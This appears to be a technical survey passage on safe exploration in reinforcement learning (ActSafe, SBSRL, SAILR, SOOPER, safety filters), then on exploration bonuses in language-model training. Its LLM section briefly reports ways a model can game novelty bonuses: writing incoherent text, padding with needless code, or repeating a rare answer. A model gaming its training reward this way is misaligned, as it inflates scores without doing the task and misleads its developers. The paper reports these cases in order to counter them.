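Because D is hard to compute, the practical version omits it. In each episode the agent may choose any policy whose estimated worst-case cost is within the budget. When the method uses neural networks, the agent estimates this cost by adding a multiple of the ensemble's disagreement to the predicted cost of each step. As in OptPess-LP, the same uncertainty raises both the bonus and the estimated cost.

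In the small experiments, an agent with a Gaussian process model explored for ten episodes and then used the model to plan how to swing up a pendulum, on its own or on a moving cart. The pendulum had a speed limit and the cart a limited track. ActSafe stayed within these limits while it explored. A version that used only the model's mean prediction was unsafe, as was OpAx, an earlier algorithm that explores where its model is uncertain but has no safety constraint. Because ActSafe was cautious, its final reward was lower than that of either alternative.

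In the larger experiments, simulated robots learned from camera images in Safety Gym, with a cost budget of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. Networks with random initial weights cannot identify safe policies, so each agent first collected data without the budget constraint for 200,000 of its five million training steps. Afterwards, ActSafe exceeded the budget much less than the other methods did, although one of them, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward.

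As and colleagues then made the rewards sparse, so that the robot got little or no guidance until it was close to its goal. On all three sparse tasks, ActSafe earned far more than an agent that pursued only task reward, and it exceeded the budget only once. This is the best evidence in the paper that a bonus helps within a safety constraint, because the rewards in the earlier tasks were enough to guide the agent without a bonus.

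The constraint also made exploration faster in one case, a cart-pole task with sparse rewards. ActSafe learned a good enough model in one million exploration steps, while OpAx needed 1.25 million. As and colleagues attribute this to the smaller area ActSafe had to cover. OpAx spent part of its time in unsafe states that were useless for the task.

### Exploration as a constraint

ActSafe earns task reward in its first stage only by accident. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turn the objective round. Their algorithm, SBSRL, maximises task reward and requires each episode to gather enough information. Let Uₙ(π) be the total model uncertainty that policy π should encounter in an episode, which is almost the same quantity that ActSafe maximises. In episode n, SBSRL solves

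maximise R(π, μₙ)

subject to C(π, fₘ) ≤ d − Δ for m = 1, …, M

and Uₙ(π) ≥ uₙ.

R(π, μₙ) is the reward that the mean model predicts, f₁ to f_M are sampled models, Δ is a safety margin and uₙ is the least uncertainty an episode may encounter. Suppose three policies meet the cost limits:

| Policy | Predicted reward | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.1 |
| B | 5 | 0.6 |
| C | 1 | 0.9 |

An agent that maximises only reward chooses A, and ActSafe in its first stage chooses C. With a threshold of 0.5, SBSRL chooses B, which gathers enough information and earns nearly as much as A. As the agent learns about B, its uncertainty about B falls below 0.5 and SBSRL switches to C. When its uncertainty about C also falls below 0.5, no safe policy meets the last constraint. SBSRL then stops exploring, drops that constraint and returns the policy with the highest predicted reward. This is A, unless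 the agent has by then certified a better policy as safe.

An agent with an ordinary bonus could also choose B, but only if the bonus had a weight between 2 and 13.3. If the designers doubled the task reward, the range would become 4 to 26.7, and an agent with a weight of 3 would switch from B to A. With the uncertainty threshold of 0.5, the agent chooses B in both cases. Like a budget for collisions, a limit on uncertainty doesn't have to be adjusted here when the task reward is rescaled, whereas a collision penalty or a bonus weight may have to be.

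The stopping rule also provides the optimality guarantee. Vignola and colleagues prove that the error in a policy's predicted reward is at most a known multiple of its uncertainty. They set uₙ so that once every safe policy's uncertainty is below it, none of their predicted rewards is off by more than ε/2. The safe policy with the highest predicted reward is then at most ε worse than the best of these policies.

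### Safety from sampled models

ActSafe's theory takes the maximum cost over infinitely many plausible models, which a computer cannot check one by one. SBSRL instead draws M models at random from the Gaussian process before training. If M is large enough, at least one of them is probably within a small distance ζ of the true rules in every state. After each episode, SBSRL clips all M models to the current confidence limits, and this cannot move the close model further from the true rules.

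Nobody knows which sample is the accurate one, so a policy has to satisfy the cost limit under all of them. The margin

Δ = ζ · √D · H² · c_max / σ

covers the remaining error, where D is now the number of state variables. With four state variables, ten steps, a c_max of 1 and a noise level of 0.1, Δ is 2,000ζ. To give up only 0.01 of the budget, the agent needs a sample that is accurate to 0.000005 everywhere.

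The agent may also need a very large number of samples. If each sample has a 10 percent chance of being close enough, 29 samples give a 95 percent chance that at least one is. But a sample's chance of being close enough shrinks exponentially with the number of state variables. With four variables at 10 percent each, it is 1 in 10,000, and the agent needs about 30,000 samples for the same 95 percent chance. In their experiments with Gaussian processes, Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples to match the computation that ActSafe needs, and they found that margins smaller than ActSafe's were enough to stay safe.

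### Pendulum, cart-pole and race car

On the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, SBSRL came close to the best possible reward and met the safety limit in every episode, over five runs per task. An agent that checked the cost only under the mean model exceeded the limit on both tasks. On cart-pole, SBSRL started with existing data because it would otherwise have had no policy known to be safe.

These runs used a shortcut in which the agent samples each step of a planned episode separately, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. Vignola and colleagues also tested the method the theorem covers, which earned −190 on the pendulum, compared with −185 for the shortcut. Both earned −275 on cart-pole and neither exceeded the limit, which suggests that the results don't depend on the shortcut.

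They then trained a remote-controlled race car to drive round a stack of tyres to a goal. The car chose an action 60 times per second, and delays in its sensors and motors made its motion hard to predict. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the budget of 15 allowed light contact. The agent started with data from 25,000 steps of real driving by a safe but mediocre policy, then practised for 75 episodes in each of three runs. With SBSRL, the car drove better than under the original policy and stayed within the budget throughout. A version that used only the average cost estimate had higher costs during training. The car used an ensemble of five neural networks, and there is no guarantee that any of them is close to the truth.

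### Tuning and lost reward

Vignola and colleagues compared the two designs directly on the pendulum task, running ActSafe with a first stage of three episodes and again with one of five. SBSRL reached a good policy sooner than either. In the first episode, SBSRL's exploration constraint made little difference because the policy with the highest predicted reward was already informative enough. ActSafe ignores the task in that episode even when pursuing reward would be informative enough. One simple task is limited evidence, and SBSRL would have less of an advantage on tasks where the informative policies all earn little reward. A separate exploration stage also has an advantage when the task is undecided, because the resulting model can be used for any task.

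SBSRL still needs tuning. ActSafe's designers have to decide how many episodes the first stage lasts, and SBSRL's have to choose the threshold. The theoretical value is hard to estimate, so Vignola and colleagues set the threshold by experiment and kept it constant during training. If it is too high, no safe policy can meet it and the agent stops exploring too early, while a threshold that is too low slows exploration. They report that performance was not very sensitive to the choice, and in theory a bad choice affects reward but not safety.

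In the experiments with Gaussian processes, SBSRL also enforced both kinds of constraint with fixed penalties, so its designers still had to choose weights. These penalties are zero when a policy meets the limits, whereas an ordinary bonus still affects the choice between policies. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), published a few months before SBSRL, presents an algorithm that uses such bonuses and combines reward, exploration and expansion in a single objective.

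### Safe regions that the agent cannot reach

Suppose the row of routes continues beyond route 3:

| Route | Reward | True collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 9 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 12 | 0.01 |

Route 6 is safe and earns the most, but the robot will never be allowed to take it, however much data it collects. Even if the robot knew the rate on route 3 exactly, it could not rule out a rate of 0.06 on route 4, which is the actual rate there. Route 4 is therefore off limits, and routes 5 and 6 are too far from route 3 for the rule to certify them.

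ActSafe and SBSRL both guarantee a final policy close to the best one within a limited set. For ActSafe, the set contains the policies it could reach by a series of certified steps, and for SBSRL, those connected to the starting set by a continuous path of policies that are safe with some margin. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) restricts its guarantee in the same way. Its agents learn to race a car and fly a drone without resets. The paper notes that an agent would have to run possibly unsafe policies to discover a disconnected region.

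Sometimes two regions of safe policies are separated only by the safety margin. Suppose the budget is 0.05 and every path to a better policy passes through one with an expected cost of 0.045. The budget alone would allow this, but a margin of 0.01 lowers the limit to 0.04 and blocks every path. SBSRL can use a smaller margin if it draws more samples. Designers can also start with a larger set of safe policies, and *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) avoids the problem by making stronger assumptions about the initial set.

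The robot can also reach a disconnected region by randomly mixing policies. It could take route 6 in 5 percent of episodes from the start and the baseline in the rest, then take route 6 more often as its estimate improves. Disconnected regions are therefore a problem for methods that certify each policy separately. With mixing, however, the robot sometimes takes an uncertified route.

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) tests such policies with less danger. SafeOpt assumes that a trial cannot be stopped once it has started, whereas GoSafe monitors the robot's state during the trial and can intervene. It first explores the connected safe region as SafeOpt does, and then learns from which states a known policy can still keep the robot safe. It then tries policies from outside the region and switches to the known policy when the robot reaches the edge of those states. If a trial ends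 without an intervention, GoSafe has found a new safe region, which it also explores. Baumann and colleagues prove that under suitable conditions it finds the best safe policy overall, and they tested it on a real pendulum.

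## Handing control to a safe policy during a run

GoSafe can interrupt a trial that becomes dangerous. Other methods run a safety check before every action. An exploring policy proposes an action, the check estimates how dangerous it is, and if the estimate is too high, the robot takes a safer action instead. Nobody has to certify the exploring policy in advance, because the check covers every action it proposes. However, the robot sometimes takes an action its policy didn't choose, which complicates learning, especially with an exploration bonus.

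### Changing one action or giving up control

A *safety filter* changes individual actions. The survey *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes three ways to do this. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for some safe one, projection picks the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed, and masking removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. A *shield* is a related device that works on a simplified version of the environment with finitely many states.

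Many projection filters use a *control barrier function* h, which is positive in safe states and zero at their edge. If h is the robot's distance from the glass cabinet in metres, the filter limits the robot's speed towards the cabinet to αh. With α = 1 per second and the cabinet half a metre away, the limit is 0.5 metres per second. If the policy outputs 0.8 metres per second towards the cabinet and 0.3 sideways, the filter reduces the speed towards the cabinet to 0.5 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. The policy outputs a new action at each step, and the limit falls as the robot gets closer, so the robot never reaches the cabinet.

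The alternative to a filter is to switch to the baseline policy for the rest of the episode. Switching requires a baseline and an estimate of the cost that the baseline would still incur from the current state, whereas a filter requires designers to know how actions move the robot and to make sure that it has a safe action in every safe state.

### Novelty behind the check

Suppose the robot reaches a fork. The left path leads to an alcove it has never visited, which carries a bonus of 5 points, and the route from there to the dock is worth another 4. The right path is worth 8 points, including its bonus. The robot plans with a learned model of the room that leaves out the check, so it expects 9 points on the left and turns left. At the entrance to the alcove, its proposed action fails the check, and the baseline takes over and earns 3 points. A bonus normally shrinks as the agent collects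 it, but the robot never entered the alcove, so the visit count is still 0 and the bonus is still 5. The robot therefore turns left again in every later episode.

The remedy is to end the simulated episode where the real robot would lose control, and to count only the 3 points that the baseline would earn from there. Turning left is then worth 3 points and turning right 8, so the robot turns right. If later data lower the estimated danger of the alcove, simulated episodes no longer end at its entrance and the bonus counts again.

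An agent that learns from real experience, without a model, can discover that turning left earns only 3 points. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that such an agent can learn to earn as much as the best safe policy without taking the filter into account. The proof requires the filter to block every action that could lead to disaster and no others, and to stay in place after training. It also requires rewards to stay the same over time, which rules out a shrinking exploration bonus. In the paper's experiments on Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, agents trained this way never violated a constraint and ended up performing at least as well as agents without a filter.

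Learning through a filter can also stall. In the barrier example, the filter changes proposals of 0.6, 0.8 and 2 metres per second towards the cabinet to 0.5. All three earn the same reward, so the agent cannot tell which is closest to being acceptable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this *action aliasing*. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 4 of 10 training runs stalled from the start. None stalled once the agent was penalised for interventions and learned the value of the action it had proposed. When it learned from the executed action instead, 1 run in 10 still stalled.

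The algorithm in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the distance between the proposed and executed actions from the reward. It stores both actions, using the proposed one to train the policy and the executed one to train the model of the environment. If it stored only the proposed action, and a command of 2 metres per second was replaced with 0.5, the model would learn that a command of 2 metres per second moves the robot at 0.5.

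### SAILR

Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, introduced an algorithm called SAILR that ends the episode, as far as the learner is concerned, at the first intervention. Let Q(s,a) be the estimated probability of disaster if the robot takes action a in state s and then follows the baseline π₀. SAILR blocks the action if

Q(s,a) − Q(s,π₀) > η,

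where Q(s,π₀) is the same probability if the baseline chooses this action too, and η is a threshold. Suppose η is 0.05 and the baseline would fail with probability 0.30 from the current state. SAILR allows an action with a risk of 0.31 and blocks one with a risk of 0.40. A fixed limit of 0.05 on the risk itself would block both, although the baseline is hardly safer than the first.

After an intervention, the learner receives a reward of −1 and nothing more, however well the baseline does afterwards. Wagener and colleagues use this penalty so that the policy learns to avoid interventions and can run without the check after training. They prove that the final policy is at most η/(1 − γ) more dangerous than the baseline, apart from estimation and training errors. Apart from training error, its reward falls short of the best policy's by at most 2P/(1 − γ), where P is the probability that the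 best policy would trigger the check. With γ = 0.99 and P = 1 percent, the maximum shortfall is 2 points out of a possible 100.

The check must leave at least one allowed action wherever it blocks one. Otherwise the agent may accept the −1 because it earned more on the way there. Wagener and colleagues probably saw this problem in a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, that had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. With a check based on a simple height prediction, the robot never broke the limit during training but consistently broke it once the check was removed. Checks that planned several steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe. On this task, all versions of SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than the three constrained methods they were compared with.

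SAILR has no exploration bonus. If designers added one only for allowed actions, the best policy would still avoid interventions, because the return from staying in control would never be negative. But if they also gave the bonus for the blocked action, a bonus of more than 1 could cancel the penalty for intervention.

### How SOOPER decides when to switch

In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Manuel Wendl, Yarden As and colleagues combine a switch of this kind with a bonus. Their algorithm, SOOPER ("safe online optimism for pessimistic expansion in RL"), keeps track of the discounted cost cₜ that the robot has incurred so far in the episode. Before step t it hands control to the baseline if

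cₜ + γᵗ Q̄(s,a) ≥ d,

where Q̄(s,a) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the proposed action and following the baseline from then on. To calculate it, SOOPER simulates the baseline in the mean model and adds w·σₙ(s,a) to the cost of every step. Here σₙ is the model's epistemic uncertainty after n episodes and w is a weight. This avoids the search for the worst plausible model that ActSafe's theory requires.

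Suppose that every scrape against the furniture costs 1, the budget is 5 and there is no discounting:

| Step | Scrapes so far | Pessimistic future cost | Total | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Exploring policy |
| 6 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | Exploring policy |
| 11 | 2 | 2.8 | 4.8 | Exploring policy |
| 12 | 2 | 3.2 | 5.2 | Baseline, until the episode ends |

If half of the future cost of 3.2 comes from uncertainty and new data halve that part, the future cost falls to 2.4 and the total to 4.4. The exploring policy then keeps control at step 12. As new data reduce uncertainty, the set of policies that the robot can follow to the end grows, although SOOPER never computes this set.

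### One bonus for exploration and expansion

SOOPER trains the exploring policy inside its model, where mistakes are harmless. A simulated episode ends where the real robot would switch to the baseline, and the agent then receives a terminal reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the baseline would earn from there. For the left turn at the fork, SAILR would give −1, while SOOPER gives up to 3 points. SOOPER's agent therefore avoids the switch only when it can do better than the baseline.

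Let r̃ be the task reward before the switch and the terminal reward at the switch. SOOPER then solves

maximise the expected total of r̃(s,a) + (w₁ + w₂) σₙ(s,a).

This problem has no constraint or multiplier, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can handle it. The exploration weight w₁ makes up for errors in the predicted reward, and the expansion weight w₂ rewards the agent for collecting data that lower the pessimistic cost. Both weights multiply the same uncertainty, so they act as one bonus, whereas ActSafe gathers data for expansion in a separate stage.

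The bonus has to be larger than exploration alone requires. In the row of parallel routes, a bonus of 12.2/√n instead of 3/√n would have kept the robot on route 2 for the 149 trips it needed to certify route 3. In SOOPER's theory, w₂ is inversely proportional to a safety margin, the smallest amount by which the cost of following the best policy and then switching to the baseline stays below d. The bonuses in OptPess-LP and DOPE depend on the slack in the same way.

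### The safety theorem and a gap in it

Wendl and colleagues prove their theorems under four assumptions:

- The environment adds independent Gaussian noise to every state.
- Rewards, costs and the next state change with the state and action at a limited rate, and the designers know the limits.
- The true dynamics are smooth enough for a Gaussian process to learn, with a known bound on their complexity.
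- The baseline meets the budget under every model that is plausible at the start, adds some Gaussian noise to its own actions, and from any state has an expected future cost no higher than the best policy's.

The first theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost is at most d in every training episode.

The switching rule does not guarantee this when accidents happen by chance. Suppose the budget is 0.05, the model is accurate, and the robot walks along the cabinet with a 4 percent chance of slipping into the glass at each step. The baseline would turn away at once and never slip. Until the robot slips, the running cost is 0, because it includes only collisions that have happened, not risks that the robot took and survived. The expected future cost before each step is 0.04, so the exploring policy stays in control. Over ten such steps, however, the chance of a collision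 is 34 percent. The proof bounds the expected cost of switching one step later by d each time, but it does not bound the sum of the risks.

SAILR's theorem accounts for this accumulation through the term η/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, η would have to be 0.0005 to keep the added risk to 0.05. SOOPER would need a similar correction, such as adding the predicted risk of each action to the running cost. The correction matters less when cost builds up in small amounts, as with the scrapes, because the running cost rises in time to trigger the switch.

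### The regret theorem

SOOPER's second theorem bounds regret over N episodes by a constant times Γ^(7/2)·√N, where Γ measures how much information the model can gain from the data. This regret includes the reward lost during training, while the guarantees for ActSafe and SAILR cover only the final policy. The bound grows more slowly than N only if Γ grows more slowly than about N^(1/7), which holds only for very smooth dynamics.

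The proof divides regret into the loss from planning with an imperfect model and the loss from needless switches, which would happen even if the robot tried to follow the best policy. Both losses shrink as the model improves. If the best policy has a safety margin of 0.5 and pessimism adds 0.1 to its estimated cost on average, the probability of a needless switch at a given step is at most 0.1/0.5 = 20 percent. If the baseline has a higher cost than the best policy in some states, SOOPER may end up with only the best policy from which it can always switch safely.

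The robot gets no data on the actions that the check blocks, so the proof relies on the noise in the baseline's actions, which occasionally produces something close to a blocked action. With one action variable between −1 and 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, relying on this noise multiplies the bound by about 3,000, apart from smaller terms. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the factor is about 10⁸⁷.

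The theoretical weights are also too large to be practical. With γ = 0.99, four state variables, environmental noise of 0.1 and the other constants set to 1, the pessimism weight w is 2,970. The expansion weight w₂ contains roughly the cube of w, about 26 billion. In the experiments, the designers choose the weights instead.

### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car, with five runs per task. They trained the baselines in simulators with altered physics, such as different pole lengths or friction, so the baselines were safe but mediocre in the real task. They compared SOOPER with other methods, including SAILR and two standard constrained algorithms, all starting from the same baseline. SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on every task, measured as an average over 128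 episodes at a time, and earned at least as much reward as any other method that did so.

Removing parts of the method showed what each contributed:

- **Ending simulated episodes.** When simulated episodes continued past the switch, costs stayed high on the cart-pole and race car tasks. With the early ending, costs fell and the robot used the baseline less and less. This is the problem from the fork, and the early ending corrected it.
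- **Bonus size.** On cart-pole, regret was lowest at an intermediate weight. With a smaller bonus the agent failed to expand the safe region, and with a larger one it spent too much time exploring. The difference shrank as training went on.
- **Pessimism.** A larger weight on uncertainty in the cost estimate made the agent meet the constraint more consistently. A smaller one gave somewhat higher reward.

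The choice of baseline affected learning speed too. In one test, the robot had to find a goal half the usual size. It learned considerably faster with SOOPER's baseline, which had learned to reach the larger goal, than with a hand-written policy that only braked. Agents that trained their exploring policy from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes, whichever baseline they used. In another test, three baselines with different degrees of caution all led to near-optimal policies without breaking the constraint.

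Wendl and colleagues also trained a real race car on a task like the one in the SBSRL experiments, with three tyres between the car and its goal. Over five runs, SOOPER ended with about twice the reward of a baseline that came from a simulator, and it stayed within the budget during training. It also improved on a second baseline, trained on 25,000 recorded steps of real driving. These results support the method in practice, but they measure average cost on tasks where many small contacts add up, so they don't test the gap in the safety theorem.

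### Training with a filter and running without one

SOOPER keeps its check after training, which is impractical on some robots because the check needs accurate sensors and fast computation. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) uses a barrier filter during training in simulation and then removes it. During training, the agent also receives a penalty whenever the filter intervenes. One part of the penalty is the amount by which the proposed action breaks the barrier condition, and the other part grows with the size of the correction. If the agent proposes a speed of 0.8 metres per second where the limit is 0.5, the two parts add up to about 0.6. The navigation task multiplies this sum by 100, so the penalty is about 60, compared with a reward of 20 for a full step towards the goal.

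They tested the policies in 1,000 random environments with obstacles:

| Training | Success with the filter | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only the filter did worse once the filter was removed than a policy that had never had one, apparently because it had learned to rely on the corrections. Nearly all of the success without a filter came from the penalty, but agents trained with the penalty alone broke the safety limits during training. Combining the two helped more when Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion. Policies trained with both then succeeded 91.7 percent of the time without the filter, compared with 87.6 percent for those trained with the penalty alone.

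The researchers also used CBF-RL to train a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, in simulation, then ran it without a filter. It avoided obstacles even when its commands directed it into them, and it climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, where a policy trained without the filter and penalty stumbled. CBF-RL has no novelty bonus. If designers added one larger than the penalty, the agent could keep proposing blocked actions. The filter would stop these actions in the simulator, but the finished policy might still propose them once the filter was removed.

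## Exploration bonuses and policy restrictions in language-model training

A language model is a policy. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and an episode is one complete response. Developers use reinforcement learning to improve models on problems with checkable answers, such as competition mathematics. A program compares the final answer with the known solution and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. As in the corridor with two buttons on each tile, the reward comes only at the end, but a language model already gets some questions right before reinforcement learning starts.

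### How samples grow alike

Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). For each question the model writes a group of responses, and each response gets an *advantage*

A = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

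Suppose a model solves a question by a common method in 30 percent of its responses and by a rare method in 1 percent, and gets the rest wrong. Both methods earn a reward of 1, but the rare one appears in only about one group in 13, and the updates reinforce the common one 30 times as often. Once the common method dominates, further increases in its probability reduce the probability of the rare one, because the probabilities have to add up to 1.

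Researchers measure this loss with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k responses is correct. Reinforcement learning usually raises pass@1 but can push pass@k for large k below that of the original model. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (Song, Kempe and Munos, 2025) found the same loss on the training questions themselves. The model in training at first solved questions faster than the original model did with the same number of samples, but by the end it had solved fewer. It also gave fewer different answers to questions it had never solved. Those questions produce no updates, so the loss of variety must have spread from the solved ones.

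### What to count when the output is text

The rules of this environment are simple, since each action adds a token to the text. *Count Counts* uses this to simplify the theory: the agent is uncertain about rewards but not about transitions. But long texts, like camera images, almost never repeat, so researchers have tried four substitutes for a visit count:

| Bonus | Basis for comparing responses | Memory of earlier groups | Where it enters the update |
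|---|---|---|---|
| Coin-flip count | Internal state after each token | Yes | Added to the advantage |
| Perplexity | Probability under the current model | Only through the model's training | Added to the reward |
| Elliptical bonus | Internal state averaged over the response | No | Added to the reward |
| Answer count | Final answer | Yes | Added to the advantage |

Suppose all eight responses are correct and one of them earns a bonus of 0.01. If the algorithm adds the bonus to the reward, GRPO's formula gives that response an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven −0.38, although they are correct too. A bonus of 0.5 would give exactly the same advantages, so the bonus's weight has no effect in such a group. If the algorithm adds the bonus to the advantage instead, only that response's advantage changes, rising by 0.01. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) adds its novelty bonus to the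 advantage because adding it earlier can shrink or distort the task reward's contribution.

### Coin-flip counts over reasoning

In *Count Counts*, a second copy of the language model reads each response. After every token, a small added network predicts 20 coin flips from the copy's hidden state, the list of numbers the copy computes internally at that point.

In theory, the bonus for a whole response is the square root of the summed variances, where each step contributes about 1/n. If 100 steps each have a variance of 1, the bonus is 10. Adding up 100 bonuses of 1 would give 100 and favor long responses too much. In practice, the algorithm also divides by the length of the response and ignores most tokens, keeping only runs of adjacent tokens with high bonuses. It also drops material unrelated to the task, such as needless code that the model might write only to increase the bonus.

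Only responses with above-average novelty for their group get a bonus, which raises a response's advantage by at most a fixed fraction of the advantage's size. With a limit of 20 percent, an advantage of 1.73 can rise to 2.08 and one of −0.58 to −0.46, so the update still discourages a wrong response however novel it is. But if every response in the group is wrong, all advantages are 0 and so is the largest allowed bonus, which means the bonus has no effect on the questions where the model most needs to explore.

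On six mathematics tests, the bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 40.5 to 42.2 percent with GRPO, and from 42.2 to 44.9 percent with its variant DAPO. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, pass@256 rose from 50 to 60 percent with GRPO, or three more questions out of 30. On Spider, a test of writing database queries, the bonus restored only some of the lost variety. It raised pass@16 from 82.9 to 85.6 percent with GRPO, but the model had scored 94.6 percent before any reinforcement learning.

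### The model's own uncertainty

Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried the hash counts that Tang and colleagues had used on Atari games. They hashed an embedding of each response, a list of numbers meant to represent its content. Most responses fell into the same cell or neighbouring ones, so the counts barely distinguished one line of reasoning from another. They attribute this to the embeddings, which they consider too crude for long chains of reasoning. An elliptical bonus doesn't sort responses into cells, but they judged that its matrix calculations would take too much computation for long embeddings.

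Their replacement is based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model finds its own response. For a response of T tokens the bonus is

b = −(1/T) Σ log π(token | text so far).

A response whose tokens each had a probability of 0.9 gets a bonus of 0.11, while one whose tokens each had a probability of 0.6 gets 0.51. Correct responses that the model considered unlikely gain the most, and confident wrong responses lose the most. An ordinary entropy bonus cannot distinguish these cases, because at each step it is the same whichever token the model picks. CDE limits the bonus to a fraction of the task reward's size, so the bonus never turns a wrong answer's negative reward positive.

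The perplexity bonus raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on four mathematics tests from 48.2 to 50.6 percent, but the gain depended on how the bonus's weight changed during training. With a constant weight, the average stayed at 48.2 percent, and with a steadily declining weight it was 48.7 percent. The best result came from a bonus that stayed strong early in training and then stopped abruptly.

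A second version of CDE trains several value estimates and uses their disagreement as the bonus. Dai and colleagues prove that this bonus approximates the elliptical bonus in linear problems. Using two estimates made almost no difference, but four raised the average from 46.5 to 48.5 percent, and sixteen raised it to 48.6 percent.

Perplexity is a less reliable sign than disagreement that a model has something to learn, because nonsense also has high perplexity. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that under methods that reward perplexity, a model can raise its novelty score by writing incoherent text.

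### Elliptical bonuses on hidden states

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) averages the model's hidden states over a response, compresses the result to 512 numbers and computes an elliptical bonus from it, without the square root. The matrix is built only from the responses in the current group. Suppose seven of eight responses have the same vector of length 1, the eighth has a vector of the same length at right angles to it, and the constant κ is 0.01. Each of the seven gets a bonus of 1/7.01 ≈ 0.14, and the eighth gets 1/1.01 ≈ 0.99.

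The algorithm discards the matrix after each batch, so a response that differs from the rest of its group every time keeps earning the full bonus, no matter how often the model has written something similar before. Unlike a count-based bonus, which shrinks with repetition, this one measures only variety within a group.

With this bonus, a 7-billion-parameter model solved as many AIME 2024 questions in 80 attempts as the same model trained with plain GRPO did in 256. On three mathematics tests, the bonus preserved or improved the original model's pass@k for large k, whereas plain GRPO lowered it. The bonus slightly reduced pass@k for some small k. The trained model's responses were also less probable under the original model, which suggests that training did more than amplify the original model's most probable responses.

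Tuyls and colleagues also used the bonus without training, to pick a varied subset from a large pool of responses. Stronger models benefited more, and the weakest sometimes did worse than with a random subset. The bonus did not help when the researchers made the sampling very random, probably because incoherent responses also look novel.

Hidden states worked here, although embeddings had failed in CDE's hash counts. One possible reason is that a hash cell erases small differences between responses, whereas the elliptical bonus measures each difference relative to how much the group varies in that direction. But the two teams also used different vectors and different models, so their results do not isolate the cause. Differences between vectors are also not necessarily useful, and *BODHI* (2026) argues that solutions which differ only in variable names or step order are not meaningful exploration.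 *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) has since added the elliptical bonus, with a weight of 0.1, to training on tasks without checkable answers.

### Bonuses for rare final answers

Final answers do repeat. Song and colleagues found that their models gave fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, even over many samples. They therefore count how often the model has given answer a to question x and add the bonus

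b = min(1, 1/√N(x,a)).

The algorithm excludes the final answer's tokens from the update so that the model cannot earn the bonus by attaching an unusual number to the same reasoning.

This bonus helped the model solve more training questions but did not reliably improve its test results. Slot machine payouts are random, so an unlucky play is a good reason to try again, but a checker always grades the same answer the same way. The model therefore gains nothing by repeating a wrong answer, and Song and colleagues suspect that these repetitions hurt performance on new questions. Subtracting a constant from the bonus fixed much of the problem. With a constant of 0.5, the model gets a positive signal for an answer it has given fewer than four times and a negative one for an answer it has given more often. If every answer in the group is correct, the algorithm omits the bonus, which would otherwise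 penalize correct answers. This version improved test results for both models tested.

A model could collect a bonus based on past answers by giving the same rare answer eight times in a row, so Song and colleagues also tested a penalty for repeating an answer within a group. On unsolved questions, the penalty raised the number of different answers in a group of eight from 4.8 to 5.4. Models trained with the penalty solved fewer training questions than those trained with the historical count, but had better pass@k for large k at the end of training.

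A bonus based on answer counts gives no extra reward for reaching a familiar answer by a new method. Hu and colleagues reward new methods with a bonus that goes only to correct responses and is larger the less a response's embedding resembles those of earlier responses to the same question. The bonus raised a small model's average accuracy on six tests from 47.1 to 51.1 percent, and pass@16 from 66.4 to 70.6 percent. Like the capped bonus in *Count Counts*, it has no effect when every response is wrong. For those questions, ExTra restarts the model from a promising partial solution.

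### Comparisons from 2026

These gains come from different models, tests and amounts of training, so they do not show which bonus is best. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* lists intrinsic bonuses but found no work that compares them on a shared benchmark. Bonuses do less well in smaller comparisons than in the papers that introduced them. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026), a bonus from random network distillation did worse on coding tasks than both plain GRPO and a method based on entropy.

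*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested a bonus on a model that searches for documents. An attempt earned a bonus of 0.1 if it retrieved a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. After training on task reward alone, the model could solve five new problems but could no longer solve one it had solved before. With the bonus, it gained four and lost three, but a technical fault stopped that run after 700 of 1,000 steps.

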